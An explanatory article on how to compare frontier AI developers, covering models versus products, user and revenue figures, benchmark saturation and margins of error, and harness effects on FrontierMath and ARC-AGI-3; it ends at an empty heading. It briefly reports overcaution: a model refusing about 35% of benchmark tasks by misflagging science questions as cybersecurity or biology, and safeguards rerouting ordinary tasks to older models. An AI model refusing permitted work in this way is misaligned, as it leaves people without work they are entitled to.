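# How to measure and compare the capabilities of frontier AI developers beyond their consumer products

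## Developers, models and products: what is being compared

A frontier AI developer is a company, or a division of a company, whose best models are at or near the highest capability yet reached. In December 2026, a small number of American and Chinese companies fit that description. Most people know them through ChatGPT, Claude or the Gemini app, and judge them by how well those products work. Each product combines a model with an interface, usage limits, a price and software that decides which model answers which request. The model is the trained system that produces the answers. A developer can have many models at once, sell some, restrict others to selected users and keep its strongest to itself for months. Anyone ranking developers therefore has to decide what to compare, and which company comes first depends on that decision.

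### One developer, many models

A developer can release one model as more than one product, as Anthropic did on 9 November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. Three weeks later, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to vetted security teams in the US public sector through a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work, according to *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

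Anthropic also sells cheaper models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) and has had at least one model that it did not sell. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*, reports that Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5, a model from July, for day-to-day work. She also reports that earlier in 2026 the company used an unreleased model to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, which took 11 days. Fable 5.2 later did the same job in 30 hours, with 1,000 agents (copies of the model, each working on its own part) running in parallel. Some of the speedup may come from the number of agents rather than from a better model.

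Anthropic's website lists its products separately from all of these models. They include the Claude chat app, Claude Code for programmers, and Claude Security. The distinction matters in practice because a product can switch models in the middle of a job, giving the customer an answer from a model they didn't choose. Deutscher writes that when a request to Fable 5.2 triggers the safeguards, the system passes it to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, both older models.

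This rerouting affects test results. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), cites a footnote in Anthropic's own results for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The two had identical weights, the numbers set during training that make up a model. Yet Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, because the cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. According to the same post, users complained in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent, but outside testers found that the model had not changed and that a filter was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

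Testers can handle such rerouting in more than one way, and none is neutral. The published results for Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, leave out nine tasks that a fallback model answered. OpenAI pointed this out when it compared its own model with Fable, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The score therefore measures neither the model alone, which did not attempt those nine tasks, nor the product, whose customers would have received the fallback's answers.

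OpenAI's range is similar. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. Customers can use both through ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex, and the API, which lets other companies' software call a model directly. OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its models with strong cybersecurity skills only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners, as Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (June 2026).

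Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic can mean comparing Astra with Fable, Sol with Opus, Codex with Claude Code, or one company's unreleased research model with the other's. Most published comparisons are of the first two kinds.

### The developers in December 2026

The research group Epoch AI defines frontier developers as the organisations with the most computing power, plus those with less that still compete globally on capability or technical progress. Its *AI Chip Users* (2026) lists the five with the most computing power in 2025 and 2026 as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Epoch says it has so far estimated computing power only for these American developers because it knows the US industry better, so the absence of Chinese companies does not reflect a judgement of their models.

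Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold the top places among public models in the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 17 November 2026) ranks Anthropic's Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed by Google's best public model, Gemini 4 Carbon, with 60 points and Anthropic's second-best, Opus 5.5, with 59. Google had opened Carbon to consumers, businesses and scientists a week earlier (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The day after the ranking appeared, Google added Gemini 4 Neon, a cheaper model for complex coding and analysis (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*).

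Meta and SpaceXAI have gone longer without a new flagship. Meta's strongest public model appears to be Muse Spark 1.3, which The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026) lists among the September releases. The Muse Ember model that followed in November competes on price. SpaceXAI's strongest public model is Grok 4.6, released in August and covered in SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

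The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. They publish many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity, six to seven months behind the best closed models. This cybersecurity result does not show which Chinese model is strongest overall.

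Any such list ages quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI each replaced a top model from early September before the end of November.

The developers also differ in how they get their computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent it from cloud companies, which Epoch AI says include Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI each belong to a company that owns large data centres. But Google DeepMind cannot use all of Google's capacity, because Google rents much of it to other firms or needs it for other parts of its business. Ranking developers by the computing power that they or their parent companies own would therefore place Anthropic and OpenAI far too low and credit Google DeepMind with chips used by others, possibly including competitors.

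### What models can do, and what developers put in

Measures of a developer fall into two groups. Output measures record what its models can do: the share of physics problems a model solves, the length of the tasks it completes, how often people prefer its images. Input measures record the developer's resources, chiefly computing power, money and staff. Epoch AI keeps databases of companies' revenue, funding, employees and computing power, and a daily archive of the jobs that Anthropic and OpenAI advertise. Inputs can change quickly. According to Epoch's figures, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

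Neither group of measures can replace the other. Output measures come closer to what most people mean by capability, but outsiders can usually apply them only to models the developer lets them use. The unreleased model that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, was not on any public leaderboard. Output measures also reflect past work, since a model on sale in December is the result of research and training from months before.

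Inputs cover the whole organisation, including work it has not made public, and give some indication of what it could attempt next, but they are weak evidence of how well it uses its resources. Two developers with equal numbers of chips may divide them differently between research, training new models and answering customers' requests, and one may have better ideas. Epoch's definition of a frontier developer allows for this by including companies with modest resources and competitive models. The inputs also overlap. Anthropic's $10 billion is computing power expressed in dollars, so adding it to the company's chips would count the same computing power twice.

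### The basic vocabulary

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Like students' exam results, models' scores are comparable only if the models are tested under the same conditions. One important condition is the **harness**, the software around the model during the test, which determines the tools and memory it has, the instructions it receives and the number of attempts it gets. When Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6.2 Astra on programming, it ran the model inside OpenAI's Codex at the maximum effort setting. The result applies to that combination, and the same model might do better or worse in another company's tool.

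The other condition is the **budget**, which is the money, time or tokens that the model may spend on a task. (A token is a word or a piece of one, and developers charge by the million.) Most current models have effort settings that let them work longer on a problem at greater cost. OpenAI said that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost. The cost difference is more striking than the score difference, but OpenAI's claim doesn't show what Astra would score if it could spend as much as Fable.

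A benchmark is **saturated** when top models score so high that it no longer separates them. One robotics test from Artificial Analysis is nearly saturated. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79, the much cheaper Sol 78 and Fable 5.2 75. Artificial Analysis is already writing harder tasks because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can do most of the basic ones. A benchmark is **contaminated** when its questions or answers have entered a model's training data. The model may then reproduce a solution it has seen, so its score overstates how well it would do on a new problem. Test makers try to prevent this by keeping questions secret or writing new ones, but outsiders can rarely inspect the training data to check.

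**Compute** is the usual word for computing power, and it has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean a capacity, such as the number of operations per second that a company's chips can perform, or an amount used, such as the total number of operations used to train one model.

Companies use different chips, so analysts convert capacity into a common unit, the **H100-equivalent** (**H100e**). They divide each chip's top speed in one standard kind of arithmetic by that of the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit measures a fleet's peak capacity, not how much useful work the chips actually do.

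### Who needs a comparison, and for what

A government concerned with security needs to know the most that a developer's systems could do in anyone's hands, and testing the public product is close to useless for this. Axios reported that in Anthropic's own tests, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows. Fable's safeguards are meant to stop its users from getting that kind of help. The government would want results for the restricted model, information about unreleased ones, and an estimate of how soon others will catch up. Epoch, for example, puts open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. When the same government buys an assistant for its tax office, it is a customer and needs a different test.

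The strongest model is often the wrong one for customers to look at. GPT-6.2 Sol scores about the same on the Intelligence Index as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's top model two months earlier, at roughly 15% of the cost per task. A high rank also doesn't guarantee usable work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI fits to the results of many benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch gave these two and four other models real tasks from its own office, none reached the standard it expects of an employee. The index is built to rank models against one another, but a firm that wants to hand over a job needs to know whether the work is good enough.

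Researchers who follow the progress of AI want to test models on work unlike typical office tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that a benchmark for this purpose should cover the fields where the best models will matter most, since many ordinary tasks already do not justify the price of Fable 5.2. GDPx has 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading. It deliberately leaves out government and real estate, so an estate agent would learn little from it. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on GDPx despite weak results in software engineering, while Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index. Both rankings can be correct because they give weight to different kinds of work.

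Investors need to judge whether a developer will still be at the frontier in two or three years and what staying there will cost. Tests of current models can't show this, so inputs and their growth are more relevant to investors than to most customers. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. Whether that is good for investors depends on how much capability and income the extra spending produces.

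## What consumer products show about a developer, and what they hide

Most comparisons of AI developers that reach the public use business measures: chatbot users, app store rank, market share and revenue. These figures tend to rise when a model improves, but they also rise for reasons unrelated to the model. Different measures also give different rankings. ChatGPT has far more users than Claude, yet Anthropic earns more than OpenAI.

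### Users, app charts and market share

Active users are the people who open a product at least once in a given period, and developers choose different periods. OpenAI told reporters in early December that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Google counts monthly users, and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) puts the Gemini app's total at more than 1 billion, up from 650 million a year earlier. Someone who opens an app every three weeks appears in every monthly count but in only a third of the weekly ones. ChatGPT's monthly total must therefore be well above 1.2 billion, and its lead over Gemini is wider than the difference between the two published figures.

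Neither count measures what people do with the product. Someone who asks for a recipe on Sunday and a programmer who keeps an agent running all week each add one user to the total.

A product's popularity can depend more on distribution than on the model. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reports that AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google's search engine, had over 1 billion monthly users by July 2026, less than a year after Google expanded it worldwide. People found it on a page they already visited every day, and most of them never chose a model. ChatGPT benefits from habit, since it came out months before Google's first chatbot. A single feature can also attract users. Google credited its image generator, Nano Banana, with 23 million new Gemini users in September 2025, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (2025).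 Those users were responding to a real capability, but the ability to generate images is poor evidence about reasoning.

App charts are even weaker evidence. Apple and Google rank apps largely by recent downloads and do not publish their formulas. In January 2025, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US chart, about a week after the company released its R1 model. Many Americans were curious about a free Chinese chatbot in the news, but ChatGPT still had many times more users. An app that most people already have gets few new downloads, and AI Mode does not appear on the charts because it needs no download of its own.

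Market share depends on what the analyst counts and which products the total includes. The audience-measurement firm Comscore counts prompts sent to seven assistants in the United States. According to Rijo, it found that between January and June 2026, ChatGPT's share fell from 70% to 50%, Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%, and the other five assistants' combined share rose from 13% to 20%. Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels or a margin of error, so a change of two or three points might mean nothing, but a 20-point fall is hard to dismiss. A product can also lose share while gaining users if the market grows faster, and ChatGPT was gaining users worldwide in the same year.

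Counts of people and prompts also miss the customers who build a developer's models into their own software. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for these customers, more than four times as many as a year earlier, while the number of Gemini app users rose by 54%. Some of the growth in tokens may come from longer reasoning rather than more work done, because a model that reasons at length before answering uses more tokens on the same question.

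### Revenue, and two ways to count it

Revenue gives more weight to customers who rely on a model heavily. Anthropic's annualised revenue crossed $30 billion in April 2026, passing OpenAI's. The Next Web reports that 80% of it came from businesses that each spent more than $1 million a year. These businesses, just over 1,000 of them, spent more in total than ChatGPT's far larger user base, most of which pays nothing.

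Annualised revenue is a projection from a short period. OpenAI and Anthropic both multiply four weeks of sales by 13, and Anthropic adds its monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. Annualised revenue of $50 billion therefore means a company took in about $3.8 billion in four weeks. When a company is growing fast, its actual sales are lower than the annualised figure. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI reported revenue of $6.7 billion and Anthropic $11.5 billion, according to the Reuters story *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, published by KSL.

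The two companies also count some sales differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a model through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue, known as gross revenue, and lists the provider's cut as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only the part it keeps, known as net revenue. The Decoder reports that OpenAI kept 20% under its former arrangement with Microsoft, so the same $100 sale added $20 to its revenue.

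US accounting rules allow both methods. The choice depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the seller, whereas OpenAI treated Microsoft as the seller on Microsoft's cloud. In April 2026, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in exchange stopped paying OpenAI 20% of the revenue from those it resells, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). A $100 resale by Microsoft should now add nothing to OpenAI's revenue, even though the customer is using the same model.

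This difference explains why Axios and other outlets reported annualised revenue of about $70 billion for OpenAI in September 2026, while the figure reported in October was $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traced the gap to accounting: investors had wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's, and the higher figure counted partner sales in full. Reports disagree on what the lower figure omits. Mills writes that OpenAI records its share of certain partner sales, while Reuters reports that the figure excludes all sales through partners such as Amazon and Google. When the lower figure came out, investors were reacting in part to a change of accounting method. The Nasdaq index fell 1.25% that day and the cloud company CoreWeave lost 8%, according to Wheatley (2026) in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized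 revenue is much lower*.

Switching Anthropic to the net method would change its revenue figure much less. A source familiar with its finances told Axios that revenue would drop by 6 to 10%. The Reuters numbers imply a drop of about 8%, because Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, and those sales made up half of its revenue last year. Anthropic keeps about 84 cents of each dollar that customers pay its partners, whereas OpenAI used to keep 20 cents of each dollar paid to Microsoft.

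| Annualised revenue, in billions of dollars | Partner sales counted in full | Only the developer's share counted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | just over 65 | about 59 to 61 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 68 to 70 | almost 50 |

The dates in the table are two months apart, and Reuters' sources expected Anthropic to reach $100 billion by the end of the year. So Anthropic was probably ahead in September by either method, but its lead is much larger when both companies count only the revenue they keep.

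Google does not fit in the table. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributes the growth to business demand for AI infrastructure and services. That total includes rent from other AI developers, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, does not report the Gemini app's revenue separately.

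Even if developers' revenue were measured consistently, it would depend on price as well as capability. A customer who switches from GPT-6 Astra to the much cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol loses almost no capability but may pay OpenAI much less. Customers can also choose weaker models because they are cheaper. Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) reports that cost-conscious customers were turning to DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and that this pushed OpenAI and Anthropic to release cheaper models.

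### Why a product can look weaker than its developer

Most people who have an opinion of a developer's models formed it on a free account. Just over 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay. The models available to free users can be far less capable than the developer's best. On 9 October 2026, Google removed Flash and Pro from free Gemini accounts, leaving only Flash-Lite. Four days later it released Gemini 4 Argon, which consumers could use only on a paid plan. Anyone judging Google by its free app would have concluded that the company's capabilities had declined, even though its best consumer model had just improved.

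A paid subscription shows more of what a developer's models can do than free access does, but not everything. Subscriptions have usage limits, and models often do better on hard problems when they work for longer. An ordinary subscriber could not run anywhere near the 1,000 agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem. Products can also route requests to a different model, so a subscriber who tests Fable on cybersecurity may be testing an older Opus model.

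Some models, such as Mythos 5.2, have restricted releases, so most customers can't use them at any price. When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, it gave the model first to a group of trusted cyber defenders, and other customers waited about two weeks. During that time, testing any version of the Gemini app would not have fairly measured Google's best work.

Some of a developer's most important work never becomes a consumer app. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and two of the company's researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Biologists use it through a database and a research website, and few of Gemini's billion users will have come across it.

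A product can also make a company look stronger than it is. Web search and access to files let a chatbot answer questions that the model alone would get wrong. Microsoft's cloud customers may be using OpenAI's models, in which case their satisfaction isn't evidence of how good Microsoft's own models are.

### Researchers test old models too

Many academic studies have the same weakness as impressions from an app. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched the OpenAlex database of academic papers for studies of language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 met its criteria, which included testing at least one named model on a practical task, mainly in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. For each paper, it compared the strongest model tested with the strongest one the public could use at the time of the test,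 using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 scores 150.

The median paper was 10.45 points behind the frontier, about 1.3 times the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, higher-tier Claude Opus 4.5. Papers were also falling further behind, by about 4 points a year.

Gringras and Salahshoor distinguish three causes. Some studies test a model that newer ones have overtaken. Others choose a cheaper model when the same developer already offers a better one, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. Others leave out the settings they used. Only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models, and 2.2% of abstracts, disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor's corrected estimate is that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. They give the hypothetical example of a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini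 without reasoning or web search and reports that language models fail at diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and doctors and regulators who read it can't tell which model failed.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of their tests, so the dates for most of the sample are estimates. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure. Researchers who report test dates may also choose models more carefully, or the estimated dates may be too late, in which case some tests were compared with models released after them. The search also missed perhaps 40% of the relevant papers, and a language model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, did most of the reading. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies on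 stronger models, so they cannot tell how many conclusions would change. Their audit is a good reason to check the model and date before citing a study on what AI cannot do, but it does not prove any particular study wrong.

### The case for judging by adoption

There is a reasonable argument for trusting customers more than test scores. A company that spends over $1 million a year on a model has probably tried it on its own work and has good reason to check the results. Its tasks are usually private, so the developer is unlikely to have trained on the answers. Customers also notice unreliability that doesn't show in an average score. A model that succeeds nine times in ten may do well on a benchmark and still be useless for a job where failing one time in ten is expensive. Businesses run trials much like Epoch's test with its own office work before they sign a contract, and they can cancel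 the contract if the model disappoints.

Widespread use is also evidence of engineering skill. A developer that serves a billion people has to make each answer cheap. Google said in July that it had cut the cost of an AI Mode response to its lowest level since launch while adding more advanced abilities. A benchmark of the model's answers would not measure this cost, although it limits how many people the developer can serve.

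Customers' money then helps pay for compute. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that its annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, while its computing capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts (LexisNexis, *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025*). That is about $10 billion per gigawatt in both years. Revenue and capacity may rise together because revenue pays for data centres, or because a developer without enough data centres has to limit how much it sells. Much of the money goes straight to suppliers. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

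But developers also get funds from investors and parent companies. OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in March, more than two years of revenue at its September rate. Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter, so it could keep buying chips for Google DeepMind even if the Gemini app earned nothing. Adoption is therefore a better guide to the future resources of OpenAI and Anthropic than to those of a developer with a rich parent company.

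In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader argument for looking at adoption. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. A hospital that buys a better model still has to decide who checks its advice and who is liable for mistakes. If the argument is right, an economist who wants to know how soon AI will change hospitals will learn more from studying how hospitals use it than from small differences in benchmark scores.

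Their argument concerns the effects of AI on society and doesn't settle which developer has the most capable models. Adoption can help a business choose a supplier or an investor judge whether OpenAI can pay its bills. It doesn't show whose model could solve an open problem in mathematics, since few customers need that. Governments can't use it to assess the danger from cyberattacks either. Anthropic, for example, deliberately limits the number of Mythos users because of what the model can do.

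## Research-level questions with known answers, and the conditions of the test

A more direct way to compare developers is to give their best models the same very hard questions and count the correct answers. If experts write the questions and already know the answers, a computer can do the marking. A score of 88% against 75% does not by itself settle which model is better at mathematics, because the scores also depend on how many questions there were, whether they were sound, and how much memory the software around each model provided.

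### How FrontierMath works

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, which expert mathematicians write and check. A typical problem would take a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest would take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The current version has 338 problems. Epoch has published twelve as samples and keeps the rest private, so scores normally come from the other 285 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 41 in Tier 4.

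Every problem needs an answer that a computer can check, often a whole number or a formula. The rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* let the model reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short Python function that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns none. The budget is 1 million tokens per problem, counting both what the model reads and writes. If the model uses 660,000 tokens, it has to answer in its next message.

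Checking only the final answer makes marking easy and consistent, but it excludes problems that ask for a proof and gives full credit to a model that reaches the right number through a faulty argument. Epoch AI says reviewers try to keep out problems that a model could answer by taking a shortcut or matching a familiar pattern. The test also doesn't cover much of a mathematician's work, such as choosing a good question.

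OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. In the first version of Tier 4, it had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch held back the other 20. OpenAI could benefit from this access without training on the answers, for instance by training its models on similar kinds of problem. A model that had benefited should do worse on the 20 problems that OpenAI has never seen. But 20 problems allow only a weak check, because even for a model that solves 90% of such problems, a gap of up to 17 points between the two sets could be due to chance.

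### Scores near the top of the scale

Tier 4 scores rose very fast in 2026. Early in the year, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10%. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on Tier 4 and 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 in Epoch's own tests, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% for the new model, and Epoch AI's *AI in math* also ranked Astra first on mathematics benchmarks overall.

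Tier 4 is saturated. GPT-6 Astra answered 40 of its 41 problems correctly (98%), so a later model can beat it by one problem at most. At the start of September, Epoch announced FrontierMath Erdős, in which models try to prove or disprove conjectures that nobody had settled.

Older science tests have the same difficulty. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested 2025 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the best already scored 94%. OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 included two newer tests, Terminal-Bench-Science and the Vals Science Index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, observes that in most of the launch charts, OpenAI's and Anthropic's top scores were similar but OpenAI's models reached any given score far more cheaply.

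GDPx still distinguishes the leading models, with GPT-6.2 Astra well ahead of Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz reports that the gains are concentrated in science-heavy fields. Because the tasks come from professional work, a lead on GDPx is evidence of ability in applied science more than in research.

Safeguards are a particular problem for science tests. On Agents' Last Exam, which is only partly a science benchmark, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, flagging science questions as cybersecurity or biology, and Opus 4.8 took over. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the evaluators therefore compared Fable with other models separately on the tasks it answered alone and on those where Opus 4.8 supplied some or all of the response.

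### How large a lead has to be

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and a different sample might have produced a different score. If a model would solve a share *p* of all problems of a certain kind, its score on a test of *n* such problems has a standard error of √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), and will fall within 1.96 standard errors of *p* about 95% of the time. For a model that solves 90% of problems, the score on a 285-question test has a standard error of √(0.09/285), or 1.8 points, and a 95% margin of error of 3.5 points either way.

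Comparing two models requires a wider margin of error because both scores can be off. If their errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √2 times as large as the margin for a single score.

| Private FrontierMath problems | Margin on one score of 90% | Lead needed between two models near 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, first version (290) | 3.5 points | 4.9 points |
| Tiers 1–3, current version (285) | 3.5 points | 4.9 points |
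| Tier 4, first version (48) | 8.5 points | 12.0 points |
| Tier 4, current version (41) | 9.2 points | 13.0 points |

The margins of error widen as scores move from 90% towards 50%. Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 13 points on Tier 4, 88% to 75%, but with 41 problems, a lead at these scores would have to be about 17 points to rule out chance at the usual 95% level. Fable 5 was probably the better model, but this result doesn't establish it. Anthropic's rise from below 10% to 88%, however, is far too large to be chance.

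Testers can detect smaller differences between models that attempted the same questions by comparing their results question by question. Suppose two models score differently on 15 of the 285 problems in the lower tiers, and one of them is right on 12 of those. Its lead is nine problems, or 3.2 points, which is less than the table requires. But if the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3.5% of the time. Without results for individual questions, a reader should treat leads of less than 5 points on Tiers 1 to 3, or 13 points on Tier 4, as ties.

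A model's answers also vary from run to run. Epoch tested GPT-5 Pro twice on the first version of Tier 4, once through the web app and once with its usual software. The model solved six problems in each run, including two that it missed in the other, for a total of eight different problems.

### The harness can change the ranking

The clearest evidence about test conditions comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The games are not research-level, and people can solve all of them. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them as turn-based environments with no instructions, where the player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. They require no language and little outside knowledge.

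The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. An average person would score well below 100%. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. A model can write notes and carry them forward, but in July 2026 OpenAI complained that the harness discarded the rest of the model's reasoning after each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a test that kept the model's reasoning and summarised old material, as OpenAI's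 own products do. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings in its official scores to keep comparisons fair. But a shared interface can still suit some models better than others. The same article describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

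By September, ARC Prize was reporting results under both conditions. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, a second harness that uses the developer's own memory features.

In November, the choice of harness reversed the order of the top two developers. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the harness adapted to OpenAI's models but 70.3% with the standard one. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness. Anthropic therefore leads by almost nine points when both models use the minimal standard harness, while OpenAI leads slightly in the best scores that ARC Prize lists.

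Both results are valid, but they are useful for different purposes. A company that builds software on OpenAI's API can switch on the memory features, so the adapted result better predicts the performance it will get. The standard harness better measures how well a model decides for itself what to write down, and it makes it harder for a developer to gain an advantage through clever software. A claim that one model reasons better than the other needs to hold on both harnesses, and here it doesn't.

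ARC Prize's *Results* also covers developers outside the top three. Its table includes ARC-AGI-2, an older test in which the model sees a puzzle and returns a grid. The model has no tools and doesn't have to remember a long game.

| Developer | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
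| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash, October version | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.8% | – |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 61.4% | 10.1% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 60.4% | – |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | 57.5% | 0.4% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-27B | 42.4% | – |

The gap between the top three and the rest is real on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3 it is probably exaggerated, because the list mixes harnesses. GPT-5.6's 7.8% comes from the standard harness, while GPT-6.2's 100% comes from the adapted one. If DeepSeek's 5.8% is also a standard result, it should be compared with the standard-harness scores of 70% and 79%. Several of the lower entries are small or cheap models, so their scores understate what their developers can do.

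### Budgets and repeated attempts

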